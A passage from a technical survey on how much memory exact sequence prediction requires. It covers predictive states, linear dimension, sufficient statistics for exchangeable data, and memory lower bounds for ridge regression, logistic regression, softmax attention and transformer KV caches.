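Individual entries may be negative, as long as the resulting string probabilities are nonnegative and add up correctly. After each symbol x, the observer multiplies the current vector by T⁽ˣ⁾ and rescales it so that its product with **r** is 1. This predictive vector determines the probability of every future, but it need not be a probability distribution itself. The rescaling leaves d − 1 free coordinates. The smallest d for which such a model exists is the linear dimension of the process.

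*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses three classes of processes: those that a finite hidden Markov model can generate, those that a finite quantum system can generate, and those that a finite generalised model can generate. Earlier work had shown that each class is strictly larger than the one before. In all three cases, the data are ordinary strings of symbols, and an ordinary computer can update the predictive vector.

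Their process Bloch Walk has four symbols, 0 to 3. A single qubit, the smallest quantum memory, can generate it, but no finite hidden Markov model can. Its linear dimension is 3, so the predictive vector has two free coordinates, u and v, which place it in a disc of radius 1. With the settings in the paper, the chance that the next symbol is 0 is ¼(1 + 0.275v). After a 0, the coordinates become

v′ = (v + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275v),

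u′ = −0.962u/(1 + 0.275v).

A 1 has the opposite effect on v. The symbols 2 and 3 do the same with u and v exchanged. From the centre, a 0 moves the vector to u = 0, v = 0.275, which makes another 0 slightly more likely. If a 2 comes next, the vector moves to u = 0.275, v = −0.264, and a 1 becomes more likely than a 0. Tracking u and v is enough to predict the process exactly.

The disc also explains why no finite hidden Markov model can generate Bloch Walk. Over different histories, the predictive vectors come arbitrarily close to every point on the edge of the disc. Any point outside the disc would give some future a negative probability. Suppose a model with m hidden states generated the process. Each predictive vector would be a weighted average of the vectors for those m states, so all the predictive vectors would lie inside some polygon. Every point of the polygon would have to give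 valid probabilities, so the polygon would lie inside the disc. But a polygon inside a disc can't come arbitrarily close to every point on the edge.

The Moon process, which Riechers and colleagues take from work by Fanizza and colleagues, has three symbols and again a linear dimension of 3. No finite quantum system can generate it. After an a, the predictive vector always returns to the same value. Suppose that k b's and l c's have followed the last a, in any order, and let

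t = k − l log 2.

Before rescaling, the vector is (eᵗ, −1 − t, −1), up to a common factor. The weight of a as the next symbol is proportional to eᵗ − 1 − t, which is zero at t = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the model never produces a negative probability even though the vector has negative entries. Another a is impossible right after an a, but has a probability of about 6% after one b and about 9% after one c.

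Since log 2 is irrational, different pairs (k, l) give different values of t, so the process has infinitely many predictive states. These states all lie on a curve in a plane. Before the first a, the vector follows a second curve.

### Processes with infinite linear dimension

Some processes have no generalised model of any finite size. The simplest way to get one is to change the distribution of the lengths of the runs of ones in the simple nonunifilar source. Every 0 returns that source to state A, so the lengths of successive runs are independent. Processes with this property are called renewal processes. Marzen and Crutchfield prove that the number of ones since the last 0 is enough to predict any renewal process.

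Let F(n) be the probability that a run consists of exactly n ones. After n ones, the probability that exactly m more follow before the next 0 is proportional to F(n + m). The linear dimension is the number of linearly independent sequences among F(m), F(m + 1), F(m + 2), ..., as functions of m. If this number is finite, each value of F is the same linear combination of the few values before it, at least from some point on, so F is a finite sum of exponentials, possibly multiplied by powers of n.

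| Distribution of run lengths | Smallest hidden Markov model | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Simple nonunifilar source, F(n) = n/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 states | 2 |
| Exponential decay with an oscillation that never repeats exactly | no finite model | 4 |
| Power law, F(n) proportional to 1/(n + 1)³ | no finite model | infinite |

The second row is another process that Riechers and colleagues studied. A quantum system with three basis states can generate it. In the third row, F falls more slowly than any exponential, so no finite linear model exists.

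An observer can still predict all three from a single number, u = 1/(n + 1). A 0 resets u to 1, and a 1 changes it to u/(1 + u). In the simple nonunifilar source, u is the belief in A. For the power law, the observer stores u and updates it in the same way, but uses a different function to turn it into a prediction. That function isn't linear in u or in any finite list of stored numbers, so the linear dimension is infinite.

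Linear dimension can also be finite and still be much larger than the number of coordinates an observer needs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) run three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk side by side and combine their five outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432. The joint predictive vector has 3⁵ = 243 entries, of which 242 are free. Because the five parts are independent, the joint vector is a product of five small vectors, and ten numbers determine it.

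Infinite excess entropy is another sign of infinite linear dimension. Excess entropy is the mutual information between the infinite past and the infinite future, and for a process of linear dimension d it is at most log₂ d bits. We can prove this by choosing d predictive vectors that span the largest possible volume. Every other predictive vector is then a combination of these, with coefficients between −1 and 1, so the probability of a future given any past is at most the sum of its probabilities under the d chosen vectors. If we take the highest probability of each future of a given length over all pasts, these maxima add up to at most d, and the mutual information is at most the logarithm of their sum.

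*Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators* notes that independent draws, Markov chains of finite order and finite hidden Markov models all have finite excess entropy, but that some well-known processes over finite alphabets have infinite excess entropy. Those processes must also have infinite linear dimension. The converse is false, because the power-law process has infinite linear dimension but finite excess entropy.

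Prediction problems with infinite linear dimension can be easy or hard. For a hard example, suppose a source emits a random string of any length, then a marker, and then the same string again. After the marker, each possible string leads to a different, completely certain future, and these futures are all linearly independent. To predict the copy, an observer must remember every symbol of the string. A single real coordinate can store all the symbols only by encoding them in its digits, and here every digit matters for prediction.

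A coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible at first, also has infinite linear dimension. After n tosses with k heads, the belief about the bias θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For a given n, the n + 1 polynomials of this form are linearly independent, so the number of dimensions they span grows without limit as n increases. The coin's excess entropy is also infinite, because an observer can always learn more about the bias from a longer record. Yet the observer needs only k and n to compute the belief.

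## Memory needed to keep learning an unknown parameter

An observer who doesn't know a coin's bias can predict its tosses from two numbers, the counts of heads and tails so far, because coin tosses form an exponential family. If the data instead come from a Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, exact prediction requires every past observation, though not their order. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem is about estimating parameters, but it carries over to prediction when a single unknown parameter governs the whole sequence.

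### From the posterior to the whole future

Suppose θ comes from a prior distribution, and x₁, x₂, … are then independent draws from p(x|θ). The observer sees the draws but not θ. Such a sequence is exchangeable, meaning reordering it doesn't change its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure, although θ may have to be an entire distribution instead of a list of numbers.

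After n observations, the probability density of the next m is

∫ p(xₙ₊₁|θ)⋯p(xₙ₊ₘ|θ) π(θ|x₁, …, xₙ) dθ,

where π is the posterior distribution over θ. The posterior is therefore enough to predict the future. The reverse is also true if θ is identifiable, which means that different values of θ give different distributions. In an endless future, the frequencies of the observations would converge to their probabilities under θ and so reveal it. A forecast of the whole future thus includes a forecast of those frequencies, which amounts to the posterior. For the coin, the probability that the long-run fraction of heads will lie between 0.4 and 0.5 is the posterior probability that the bias lies there.

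Two pasts therefore belong to the same predictive state exactly when they lead to the same posterior. For samples of the same size, this happens when their likelihoods are proportional, so the predictive state is the minimal sufficient statistic for θ. (This assumes that the prior doesn't rule out any region of θ and that the densities vary continuously with θ. An observer who had narrowed the Cauchy centre down to two candidates would need only one number.)

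Bernardo and Smith's chapter *Modelling* (1994) informally proves that a summary of an exchangeable sequence is enough to predict future terms if and only if it is enough to compute the posterior. *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models* (Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini, 2000) proves this rigorously and shows that both properties agree with classical sufficiency, apart from a set of distributions with prior probability zero.

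By the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, densities that meet its conditions must form an exponential family if a continuous summary with fewer coordinates than there are observations is enough to predict the whole future exactly.

Fortini and colleagues also derive an exponential family from assumptions about predictions alone. They assume that the sample mean is enough for prediction, and add conditions ensuring that the limiting predictions give probability zero to exactly the sets with zero volume. The log-likelihood ratio for the whole sample, φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ), then depends only on x₁ + … + xₙ, so φ must be linear and the densities have the form h(x) exp(β·x − A(β)).

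A summary of k numbers also implies a parametric model under different conditions, which Fortini and Petrone (2024) give in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*. If the summary is a continuous function of the sample's empirical distribution, and small changes in the summary cause only small changes in the predictions, uniformly over all sample sizes, then the summary converges to a parameter that determines the distribution of the data. For the coin, the fraction of heads converges to the bias.

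Some priors allow no such summary. Under a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions, the probability that the next observation falls in a set A is

(αP₀(A) + n_A)/(α + n),

where n_A is the number of earlier observations in A, P₀ is the initial prediction and α is the weight given to it. One count answers a question about one set, but answering the question for every set takes the whole sample apart from its order.

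### Predicting only the next observation

An observer who only has to predict the next observation may need much less memory. Take the unlabelled mixture, in which each observation comes from f with unknown probability w and otherwise from g. The predictive density of the next observation is mf(x) + (1 − m)g(x), where m is the posterior mean of w. The single number m is enough for this prediction, even though the minimal sufficient statistic has n coordinates.

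The missing information matters when the observer learns from another observation. Let f and g again be normal with variance 1 and means 1 and −1, and suppose every w is equally plausible at first. By symmetry, the samples (−0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 2) both give m = 1/2, so they lead to the same prediction. If the next observation is 2, m rises to about 0.65 after the first sample but only to about 0.60 after the second. The second sample is stronger evidence that w is near 1/2, so the new observation moves m less.

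This example also shows a gap in a claim about neural networks. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) conclude that if a network's internal vector determines the correct distribution of the next item in an exchangeable sequence, at every length, then the vector must be a sufficient statistic. Their proof uses Bernardo and Smith's equivalence, which concerns predictions of the whole future, not just the next item. In the mixture, m determines the next prediction at every length but is not sufficient.

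The conclusion does hold if the summary is also recursive, meaning that its old value and the new observation determine its new value. An observer with such a summary can predict one step, update, and predict the next, so the summary is enough to predict any number of steps. *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (2014) uses this fact to search for the minimal sufficient statistic, and *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) extends it to continuous data. The posterior mean m isn't recursive, since the same m and the same observation led to 0.65 in one case and 0.60 in the other. For mixtures of Markov chains, *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) shows that the last symbol and the transition counts are enough to predict the whole future whenever they are enough to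 predict the next step.

### Ridge regression

Many learning algorithms output one best-fitting value of a parameter instead of a posterior. Alvarez studies how much such an algorithm has to store if its output after every new example must exactly match the result of refitting the entire history.

Ridge regression is the simplest case. Each example pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with a label y, a list of p numbers. The algorithm predicts Wx, where the p × d matrix W minimises the sum of squared errors plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. Let

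C = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ.

Then W = MC⁻¹. The current predictor W has dp entries. But any continuous summary that gives all current predictions, and also the correct predictions after one arbitrary new example, needs exactly

dp + d(d + 1)/2

coordinates. The extra d(d + 1)/2 are the entries of the symmetric matrix C. With 1,000 inputs and one output, the predictor has 1,000 coordinates and the full state has 501,500.

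If the noise is normal with variance 1 and the entries of W have independent normal priors with variance 1/λ, then W is the posterior mean and C⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of each row. The algorithm outputs only the mean, but it needs the covariance to compute how far a new example should move that mean.

The proof recovers C from the algorithm's responses. Let P = C⁻¹. When a new example (k, y) arrives, the predictor becomes

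W + (y − Wk)Φ(k)ᵀ, where Φ(k) = Pk/(1 + kᵀPk).

Suppose two histories lead to the same stored state. Then they must have the same W. If we append the same input k to both, with a label that exceeds the prediction Wk by 1 in its first entry, both predictors must change in the same way. This change determines Φ(k), and Pk = Φ(k)/(1 − kᵀΦ(k)). Repeating this with each coordinate direction as k determines all of P, and hence C and M, so the two histories must share the same C and M. With d examples, we can produce any M together with any C for which C − λI is positive definite. These pairs form an open set of dimension dp + d(d + 1)/2, and each pair needs a different state. By invariance of domain, the state needs at least that many coordinates.

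Storing C and M achieves this number, as in the long-established recursive least squares algorithm. If there are at least two inputs and the number of examples is known and at least d, restricting all inputs to length 1 lowers the requirement by only one coordinate, because the diagonal entries of C then have a known sum.

Alvarez gives a small example in which two histories have the same predictor but need different updates. Let d = 2, p = 1 and λ = 1/4. Each history has two examples, all with label 0:

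| | First input | Second input | Off-diagonal entry of C | Weights after the new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | (0.81, 0.31) | (0.31, 0.81) | 1/2 | (4/7, −2/7) |
| History B | (0.81, −0.31) | (−0.31, 0.81) | −1/2 | (4/7, 2/7) |

The diagonal entries of C are 1 in both histories, and both predictors are zero everywhere. If we then add an example with input (1, 0) and label 1, the first weight has to rise. The old labels were zero, so the second weight has to keep the old predictions close to zero. It must therefore be negative in history A, where the two input coordinates had the same sign, and positive in history B, where they had opposite signs.

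For the input (0, 1), the correct prediction is now −2/7 after one history and 2/7 after the other. An algorithm that stored the same state for both histories would give the same prediction after both. Its best choice is 0, which has a squared error of 4/49, or about 0.08.

One such algorithm is the basic delta rule, which corrects a stored matrix S in proportion to its current error. Given an input k with label y, it changes S to S + β(y − Sk)kᵀ. If S starts at zero and every label is zero, the error is always zero, so S stays at zero and stores nothing about the inputs. DeltaNet, a family of recurrent networks, builds on this rule, but Alvarez doesn't extend the conclusion to every variant, because some may store the missing information elsewhere in their state.

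### Which losses allow a state of fixed size

In ridge regression, the state grows with the number of inputs but not with the number of examples. To find out which other learning problems have this property, Alvarez replaces the squared error with a general loss ρ. For a single output, the algorithm picks the weights w that minimise

F(w) = R(w) + Σ ρ(xᵢᵀw − yᵢ).

The loss ρ is smooth, convex and not constant, and R is a fixed, smooth and strongly convex penalty. Inputs and labels can be any real numbers.

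Each example contributes the gradient xρ′(xᵀw − y), which is a function of w. Two histories lead to the same weights after every possible new example exactly when these gradients add up to the same function. To see why, pick any target w and any number t₀ with ρ′(t₀) = c ≠ 0. For the first history, add an example with

x = −∇F(w)/c and y = xᵀw − t₀.

An example whose gradient at w is −∇F(w) cancels the first history's gradient there and makes w its new minimum. If the same example also moves the second history's minimum to w, the second history must have had the same gradient at w. If this holds for every w, the two gradient functions are equal. They stay equal as further examples arrive, because each example adds the same term to both.

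When exp(−ρ) and exp(−R) can be rescaled into a noise density and a prior density, F is the negative log posterior, up to a constant. The algorithm returns only the posterior's peak, but an exact update requires the whole posterior.

The minimum number of coordinates is the number of linearly independent gradient functions, just as it is the number of linearly independent log-likelihood ratios in the theorem for independent samples. Alvarez proves that the number of linearly independent gradient functions is finite if and only if ρ is a polynomial.

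Suppose it is finite. Take inputs whose first coordinate is a > 0 and whose other coordinates are zero, set the label to −b, and vary only the first weight, t. The functions ρ′(at + b), for all a > 0 and all b, then span a finite-dimensional space V. Changing b shifts a function along the t axis, and changing a stretches or compresses it along that axis, so V contains every shifted and rescaled version of each of its members.

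A derivative is a limit of differences between shifted copies of a function, divided by the size of the shift. A finite-dimensional space of functions contains such limits, so differentiation maps V to itself and we can represent it by a matrix D. Let Tₐ be the rescaling that turns f(t) into f(at). By the chain rule, DTₐ = aTₐD, and therefore

Tₐ⁻¹DTₐ = aD.

So D and aD have the same eigenvalues for every positive a. If D had a nonzero eigenvalue μ, every positive multiple of μ would also be an eigenvalue, but a finite matrix has only finitely many. All the eigenvalues are therefore zero, and by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem some power of D is zero. Differentiating any function in V enough times then gives zero, so every function in V is a polynomial. In particular, ρ′ is a polynomial, so ρ is too.

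Conversely, if ρ is a polynomial of degree D in the ordinary sense, the total loss is a polynomial of degree at most D in the d weights. Such a polynomial has C(d + D, D) coefficients, where C(·, ·) is here the binomial coefficient. The constant term doesn't affect the minimum, so the exact state has

C(d + D, D) − 1

coordinates. With ten inputs, this is 65 for squared error and 1,000 for a fourth-power loss. Even among histories with the same current weights, the state needs all but d of these coordinates, which leaves 55 and 990. For a loss that isn't a polynomial, the requirement has no upper limit even among such histories.

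Alvarez credits the underlying facts about function spaces to Anselone and Korevaar (1964) and Mattner (2000). The new part is applying them to learning algorithms, using ordinary examples that can't be reweighted.

This result depends on the range of possible data. Suppose the only input always equals 1 and ρ(t) = eᵗ. The gradients then add up to eʷ Σ exp(−yᵢ), so storing one number is enough, even though the loss isn't a polynomial. The argument fails here because it relies on rescaling the input, which is impossible when the input is fixed. If the input can vary, the functions eᵃʷ for different input values a are linearly independent, so the state has to grow. A state of fixed size can also be enough when the sets of possible inputs and labels are finite, because the algorithm can count how often each example has occurred.

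### Logistic regression on bounded data

Alvarez shows that logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, needs more and more memory even when the data are bounded. The setup has one input x, a label y that is 1 or −1, the loss log(1 + exp(−yxw)), and the penalty λw²/2.

Choose N different inputs a₁ < … < a_N between 1 and 2, and include each one twice, once with each label. By symmetry, the best weight is always zero. The derivative of the total loss is

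λw + Σ aᵢ tanh(aᵢw/2).

If we add an example with a small positive input b and label 1, the new best weights for different values of b give us this derivative over a short interval. The derivative is analytic, so its values on that interval determine it everywhere. For large w, each term approaches its limit aᵢ at a rate of about exp(−aᵢw), so we can identify the smallest input from the slowest term. Subtracting that term lets us identify the next smallest input, and repeating this recovers all N. Any continuous summary that gives the correct new weight for every small b therefore needs at least N coordinates.

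Storing the curvature of the loss at the current weight, or any fixed number of higher derivatives, isn't enough. Matching the derivatives up to order 2K + 1 determines only K sums of even powers of the inputs, which leaves N − K dimensions of histories after which the weight responds differently to new examples.

These differences can be tiny. With λ = 1, a history with inputs 1.1 and 1.7 and one with inputs 1.3 and about 1.552 both have best weight zero and curvature 3.05. After a new example with input 1 and label 1, the best weights are both about 0.152 and differ by about 0.00005. Alvarez notes that the result sets no minimum error for approximate methods. An algorithm that keeps only the weight and the curvature is accurate for small updates because its error shrinks with the square of the update's size.

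### Softmax attention

Attention computes a weighted average of stored values. Each earlier token has a key k, with d coordinates, and a value v, with p coordinates. For a query q, the output is B(q)/Z(q), where

Z(q) = Σ κ(q, kᵢ) and B(q) = Σ κ(q, kᵢ)vᵢ,

and κ is a positive weighting function. If all the values so far are zero, the output is zero whatever the keys are. But suppose a token arrives with weight 1 and value 1. The output becomes 1/(Z + 1), which is 1/2 if Z was 1 and 1/10 if Z was 9. Exact continuation therefore requires B and Z separately, not just their ratio.

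How many numbers this takes depends on κ. If all the functions κ(·, k) are combinations of r fixed functions, as in linear attention, r(p + 1) numbers are enough for a history of any length. Alvarez proves that this is also the minimum when tokens can carry arbitrary positive weights.

Softmax attention, the usual kind in transformers, has κ(q, k) = exp(q·k). These exponentials are linearly independent for different keys, so Z determines all the keys, and B then determines the values. For N distinct keys, the minimum is exactly N(d + p) coordinates, the same as storing every key and value. Even if all the values are zero, the minimum is still Nd. These counts assume real-valued keys. If the keys come from a finite set, an algorithm can instead add up the tokens for each possible key.

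Someone who combines sensor readings and keeps only the combined estimate and the sensors' relative weights loses the same kind of information. Two equally precise sensors each get weight 1/2, whether their precision (the reciprocal of the variance) is 1 or 100. A third sensor with precision 1 should get weight 1/3 in the first case and 1/201 in the second. For readings with d coordinates, Alvarez shows that storing the missing precision matrix can again take d(d + 1)/2 coordinates.

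### Storing the state in a limited number of bits

The dimension counts assume continuous summaries, so they don't apply to a summary that packs several numbers into the digits of one. For ridge regression, Alvarez also proves a bound that doesn't assume continuity. It allows the encoder to use any rule, including a random one, to turn the history into one of 2ᴮ stored values, where B is the number of bits.

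All the histories in this problem consist of d examples with zero labels, so the current predictor is zero and takes no bits to store. The matrix P = C⁻¹ is random, within a range that keeps the problem numerically well behaved. After encoding, the algorithm receives an example with label 1 and a random input of length 1, and has to give the updated prediction for another random input of length 1. With s = d(d + 1)/2, the smallest achievable mean squared error is of order

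(1/d) 2^(−2B/s),

up to constant factors that don't depend on d or B.

The exponent comes from dividing B bits among the s free entries of the matrix P. Each entry gets B/s bits on average, which leaves an error proportional to 2^(−B/s), and squaring this error gives the formula. No other code can improve the exponent, because 2ᴮ stored values can't cover an s-dimensional region any more finely, and matrices that are far apart give different predictions on average. Halving the typical error takes s more bits, which is 2,080 bits for 64 inputs and 500,500 for 1,000. The code that attains this rate compresses a complete history at once, and Alvarez doesn't give an efficient way to update it as examples arrive.

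Approximate learning can also work for losses that aren't polynomials, if the algorithm stores an accurate approximation of the gradient function. If this approximation is accurate to within δ throughout the relevant region, and the algorithm solves for the new minimum with a remaining gradient of at most η, the updated weights are off by at most (δ + η)/λ, where λ now measures how strongly convex the total loss is. One such approximation replaces ρ′ with a polynomial whose error is at most ε. Then δ is ε times the sum of the lengths of all the inputs, so it grows with the amount of data. For attention, 1% errors in Z and B, relative to Z, change later outputs by at most about 2% of the largest value's length. A small error in the current output doesn't guarantee that later outputs will be accurate.

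Alvarez makes no claim about trained models. The exact counts don't apply if a network discards old data by design, changes its features as it learns, or optimises something other than the total loss over its history. A system that keeps all its past examples, or a transformer that keeps its full key–value cache, satisfies the bounds because it stores the history. To test a trained network, Alvarez suggests first establishing that its updates target one of these computations, then giving it histories that lead to identical predictions, adding the same new example to each, and comparing the outputs.

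## Must a network of fixed width approximate? The argument premise by premise

The lower bounds on memory suggest an argument that a network of fixed width can't predict certain processes exactly. It has three premises:

1. The process has no exact continuous summary of fixed dimension.
2. The network carries only a state of fixed dimension from one observation to the next.
3. Optimal prediction requires an exact summary.

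If all three are true, the network's predictions must differ from the optimal ones after some histories. This happens, for example, when a recurrent network reads Cauchy observations with an unknown centre. If its state has 1,000 coordinates, at least two different samples of 1,001 observations lead to the same state, even though the optimal predictions after them differ.

This conclusion concerns what a network could compute with the best possible weights. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) separates this question of capacity from whether training finds those weights. The conclusion also sets no minimum size for the errors.

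### Processes with and without a fixed summary

For an observer who knows n, exact prediction of the whole future takes these numbers of coordinates:

| Process | Coordinates after n observations | Premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal draws, unknown mean and variance | 2 | false |
| First-order autoregression, unknown coefficient and noise | 4 | false |
| Uniform draws between 0 and an unknown θ | 1 | false |
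| Hidden Markov model with m states and known matrices | at most m − 1 | false |
| Renewal process with known power-law run lengths | 1 | false |
| Cauchy draws, unknown centre | n | true |
| Unlabelled mixture of two known densities, unknown weight | n | true |
| First-order moving average, unknown θ | n | true |
| Cubic sensor | no fixed number, for smooth filters | true |

Premise 1 is false for Mess3 because two coordinates describe every belief state, even though the belief states form a fractal. A network trained only on Mess3 can store the process's matrices in its weights and use its state for the belief alone. A network trained on many sources has to infer from the context which one it is reading, like an observer who doesn't know the parameters, so premise 1 is more likely to be true for it. Language models are closer to this case, since their training text comes from many authors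 and covers many subjects.

With real-valued data, a network's construction forces its summary to be continuous. Its layers multiply by matrices and apply continuous functions such as tanh, so in exact arithmetic the recurrent state is a continuous function of the observations. The state's rate of change is also bounded near every point, which rules out the continuous function Denny used to encode many real numbers as one. The network also can't pack several observations into the digits of one number, because that operation is discontinuous.

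The objection succeeds for tokens. A recurrent network of width one can pack a whole string into one coordinate with the update z′ = (x + z)/k, so Premise 1, as stated, is never true of tokens. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces conflicting results about these networks to different assumptions about arithmetic. The proof that recurrent networks are Turing-complete (able to run any program) assumes exact arithmetic. For text, an argument that a network must approximate has to be based on the number of bits instead of the number of coordinates.

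Premise 1 also requires sequences of unlimited length. If the context contains at most N real-valued observations, N coordinates are enough for any process, because the network can keep each observation in its own coordinate. The update is linear, since it moves every stored value along one place and puts the new observation first. A state with 4,096 coordinates can hold 4,096 sensor readings, so its dimension cannot force an error before the 4,097th reading.

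Some networks need more coordinates than the process does because of how they combine observations. *It Just Takes Two* (2026) studies networks that average features of individual observations. Using the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, it states that such an average, together with the sample size, is sufficient only when the distributions have an exponential form.

The maximum of a uniform sample does not meet this condition, because no average of features equals it. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves that a network that sums continuous features of up to M numbers needs M coordinates to compute their maximum exactly, although one coordinate is enough to keep a running maximum.

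Approximating the maximum is much easier. For positive numbers, the network can add their twentieth powers and take the twentieth root. For 2, 3 and 5 this gives about 5.00001, and higher powers come closer. For some continuous functions of M numbers, however, a sum of features needs M coordinates even to approximate the function arbitrarily well.

### Width and memory in a transformer

Recurrent networks and state-space models satisfy premise 2 by design, but a standard transformer doesn't. Its width is the size of the residual stream at one position, but each new position can also read the key–value cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes how every layer appends a key and a value to this cache for each token. With 32 layers, 8 key–value heads per layer and 128 coordinates per head, the cache grows by 65,536 numbers per token. After 100,000 tokens it holds about 6.6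 billion numbers, while the width hasn't changed.

The cache's growth matters because a summary of fixed size cannot always replace it, as Haris and Onak (2025) prove in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*. Suppose the keys and values have d coordinates, with d at least a constant times log n. Then any algorithm that reproduces attention over n tokens to within a constant factor, with probability at least 9/10, needs on the order of nd bits of memory.

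Haris and Onak's proof uses two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a table of n rows with d bits each. She enters each row as the value of one token and chooses keys that are almost perpendicular to one another. She then gives Bob the algorithm's memory. To read a bit in row i, Bob enters a large multiple of key i as the query. With 1,000 rows, their choice of multiple puts at least 99.9% of the attention weight on row i, so the output is almost exactly that row. Since Bob can recover any bit, the memory must hold about as many bits as the table.

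This bound and Alvarez's exact count for softmax attention both grow with the number of tokens, and both cover arbitrary inputs. When the data have a short predictive summary, a much smaller cache could support the same predictions. Haris and Onak therefore expect the best compression methods to adapt to the structure of the data.

Some transformers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so their cache stops growing once it is full, and premise 2 is then true. A transformer with full attention also has a maximum context length in practice, but up to that length it keeps a cache entry for every token.

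The cache is useful only if a vector of fixed width can extract the right information from it. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformers Are Universal In-Context Learners* that it can, to any desired precision. Suppose each token is a vector of d real numbers in a closed, bounded region, and the desired output has d′ coordinates and depends continuously on the current token and on the distribution of tokens in the context. Then for every ε > 0, some transformer comes within ε of the desired output for all contexts, with any number of tokens. Its vectors have at most d + 3d′ coordinates and its layers at most d′ heads, however small ε is. If the inputs and outputs are single numbers, a width of four and one head per layer are enough.

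The proof relies on weighted means, which attention heads compute. If the tokens are numbers y and the weights are proportional to exp(cy), a head returns

Σ y exp(cy) / Σ exp(cy).

The samples (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−3, 3) all have an ordinary mean of zero, but their weighted means with c = 1 are 0, 0.76 and 2.99. The weighted means for all values of c determine the whole distribution of tokens, because their derivatives at c = 0 give the distribution's moments. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, sums of products of such means can approximate any continuous function of the context.

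The transformer can compute these products one factor at a time. It keeps the current token in d coordinates and uses the other 3d′ for the latest weighted mean, the running product and the running sum. For each new factor, it reads the context again, which a network that sums features once and discards the observations cannot do. Greater precision may therefore require more layers, but not more width.

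The theorem doesn't bound how many layers or parameters a given precision requires, and it doesn't cover rotary embeddings, a common method of encoding token positions. It also concerns only what a network can represent, and doesn't show that training would find it. Without position information, the context affects the output only through relative frequencies, so the output is the same after two heads in two tosses as after ten heads in ten. If every bias was equally plausible at first, the chance of another head should be 3/4 after two heads and 11/12 after ten.

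For causal transformers, which read only earlier tokens, Furuya and colleagues attach a time to each token and require the distribution of tokens to change at a bounded rate over time. Contexts of at most N tokens always satisfy some such bound, but the bound may have to grow with N.

*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2026) treats longer sequences as finer samples of the same stretch of a continuous signal. It proves that one causal transformer can approximate a family of causal maps at every length if and only if the maps converge to a continuous map on signals as the sampling becomes finer.

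Text doesn't fit this description well, because adding words extends a passage instead of sampling it more finely. Furuya and colleagues measured how the largest difference between two vectors grows with their distance in the sequence. The fitted exponent averaged between 0.09 and 0.34 for learned features of six physical time series, but only about 0.01 for text embeddings. An exponent near zero means that neighbouring vectors can differ almost as much as distant ones. The measurements cover particular embeddings at finite lengths, so they don't rule out a smoother representation of text.

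### What the next token requires

A probability distribution over a vocabulary of V tokens has V − 1 free coordinates, no matter how long the past is. So a vector of V − 1 numbers can hold the optimal next-token distribution exactly, even for a process whose predictive states need unlimited memory.

In most language models, the final vector has fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. With 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 100,000, it can produce at most a 4,096-dimensional subset of the 99,999-dimensional set of distributions over tokens. Because of this limit, the network may have to be wide even when there are finitely many states. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) cites a result by Svete and Cotterell that, for some finite automata,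 the width of an equivalent recurrent language model must grow in proportion to the number of states.

Whether a network has to represent only the next-token distribution depends on where it stores past tokens. For example, when the source repeats a random string after a marker, a transformer can look up each symbol in its cache, so its final vector needs to represent only the next symbol, but a recurrent network has to carry all the remaining symbols in its state.

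Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* contains a theorem that makes this precise for recurrent states. Let Sₜ be a summary of the past that satisfies two conditions:

- Given Sₜ, the rest of the past has no further information about the next observation Xₜ₊₁.
- A fixed function τ updates the summary, so that Sₜ₊₁ = τ(Sₜ, Xₜ₊₁).

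Then, given Sₜ, the rest of the past adds no information about the whole future, because an observer can predict one step, update the summary and predict again.

Premise 3 therefore holds for a recurrent network that must predict every next token optimally. Its state must determine the predictive state, even if it is trained only to predict the next token.

The final vector of a transformer need not satisfy the second condition. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, prove that this vector is sufficient for the whole future if it gives the correct next-token distribution and, together with the next token, determines the next final vector. They point out that ordinary training rewards only the first property, because attention can look up past tokens. Their method adds a second training objective, in which a small network predicts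 the next final vector from the current one and the next token. Transformers can learn such summaries without this objective, since Shai and colleagues found belief states represented linearly in the residual stream of transformers trained without it.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) divides the excess log loss of a prediction into a part due to information the representation has lost and a part due to the output layer misusing the information it has. If a final vector omits something that matters only for later tokens, neither part of the current loss increases. A transformer can still recover the omitted information from its cache, but a recurrent network that has dropped it from its state will have a higher loss on those later tokens.

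Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi also give a way to identify a predictive state without knowing in advance which properties of the future to track. They use random features, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the next few observations plus a random shift. If the predictive states have p dimensions, the expected values of 2p + 1 such features identify the state with probability one. This requires different states to give different distributions over those next few observations, and the distributions to vary analytically with the state. The set of states must also be closed, bounded and describable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities.

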